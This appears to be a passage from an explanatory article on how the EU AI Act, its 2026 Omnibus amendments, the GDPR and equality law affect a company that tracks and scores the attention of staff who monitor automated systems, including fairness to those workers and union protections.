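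The Omnibus also softened employers' duty to train staff. They previously had to ensure that people working with AI had a sufficient level of "AI literacy", but now they only have to take measures to support its development.

The Commission published the draft classification guidelines on 19 May 2026, and Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of the year. The guidelines will not be legally binding, but authorities are likely to use them as a starting point.

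### What data-protection law adds

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already applies to test scores and gaze records whether or not the software is AI, so the company cannot wait until 2027 to comply with it.

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the use of especially sensitive data, including health data and biometric data used to identify a particular person, unless an exception applies. The AI Act's definition of biometric data is broader and does not depend on identification. Gaze recordings can therefore be biometric data under the AI Act without being sensitive under the GDPR, for example if the company uses the rota, not the recordings, to identify who is at the desk.

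The same recordings become health data if they reveal something about a monitor's health, such as a sleep disorder. Whether an attention score counts as health data is less clear. It might reveal no more about health than a typing test does, but a company that uses it to infer that someone has attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) is handling health data. An exception in Article 9 allows a health professional bound by secrecy to assess an employee's capacity to work. That could let a company doctor declare someone fit for duty, but it would not necessarily let the doctor pass detailed scores to the people who configure the screens.

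Employers can rarely rely on consent as the legal basis for profiling staff who monitor automated systems. Under the GDPR, consent must be freely given, and an employee who expects a refusal to count against her is not free to refuse. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together national regulators, concluded in its 2020 guidelines that consent cannot be the legal basis for most uses of employees' data because of the nature of the employment relationship. It allows exceptions where refusing has no adverse consequences.

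The company will therefore usually need another legal basis, such as its legitimate interest in preventing accidents, and will have to show that the tracking is necessary for that purpose. The lack of evidence for individual adaptation makes this harder to show. If overseers would catch as many faults when everyone is given fewer screens, the company will struggle to explain why it needs anyone's attention score. A short trial comparing the two designs might be easier to justify than permanent tracking.

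The Omnibus makes it easier to check the tool for bias. It lets deployers of high-risk systems process sensitive data for this purpose in exceptional cases, under strict safeguards. The company could then check whether its test gives low scores to disabled monitors who catch as many faults as their colleagues.

### Is it fair to the monitors?

The best argument for adaptation is that it can keep people in jobs from which selection would exclude them. If the company employs 40 monitors and its test correlates at .30 with performance, about eight of the 20 lower scorers would still perform better than average. Dismissing all 20 would put those eight out of work, while giving them extra alerts might only annoy them.

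Some disabled people may have a legal right to adaptation. The EU's employment equality directive of 2000 requires employers to make reasonable accommodation for disabled workers unless this would be a disproportionate burden. A worker with ADHD who monitors an automated system might be entitled to fewer screens, even though the AI Act does not require the company to offer them. She could ask for this without the company testing everyone.

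However, a person can keep her job and still be harmed by the change. The European Commission points out that complex or visible tasks can lead to promotion, while repetitive tasks may in practice prevent it. Someone given fewer screens to monitor gets less practice with difficult faults, so she may look less capable after two years than she did at the start. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 57* explains that such systems are classed as high-risk because of their effects on workers' career prospects, livelihoods and rights.

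A company that scores the people who monitor its systems in order to help them may later use those scores to choose whom to dismiss when it cuts jobs. The Act classifies using AI for this purpose as high-risk but does not forbid it. It also requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months, unless other laws, such as data-protection law, provide otherwise. If those logs include gaze records, the company might find it hard to keep a promise to delete everything at the end of each shift.

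The records can also shift blame for a badly designed task onto the person doing it. After an accident, the company could show that the monitor had a low score and was looking away when the system missed the fault. That evidence would sound damning even if most of her colleagues would have missed the fault too, as two thirds of participants did in the experiment with near-perfect automation. In 2022, the policy scholar Ben Green made a related argument that people often cannot provide the oversight that policies on government algorithms expect of them, and that such policies let agencies and vendors avoid accountability. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a forum post, describes his alternative, institutional oversight, in which an organisation must justify and evaluate the system before using it, subject to democratic review.

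Records could also protect a monitor. If the company planted the same fault in a simulator for all 40 monitors and 30 missed it, she would have good evidence that the display was the problem. But she could use this evidence only if the company kept the whole group's results and let her see them.

Unions could negotiate for that access. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the amended Act still allows national laws and collective agreements to give workers more protection. An agreement could bar the company from using attention scores in discipline or dismissal, set a date for deleting them, and require the company to publish how many faults the whole group misses with each display.
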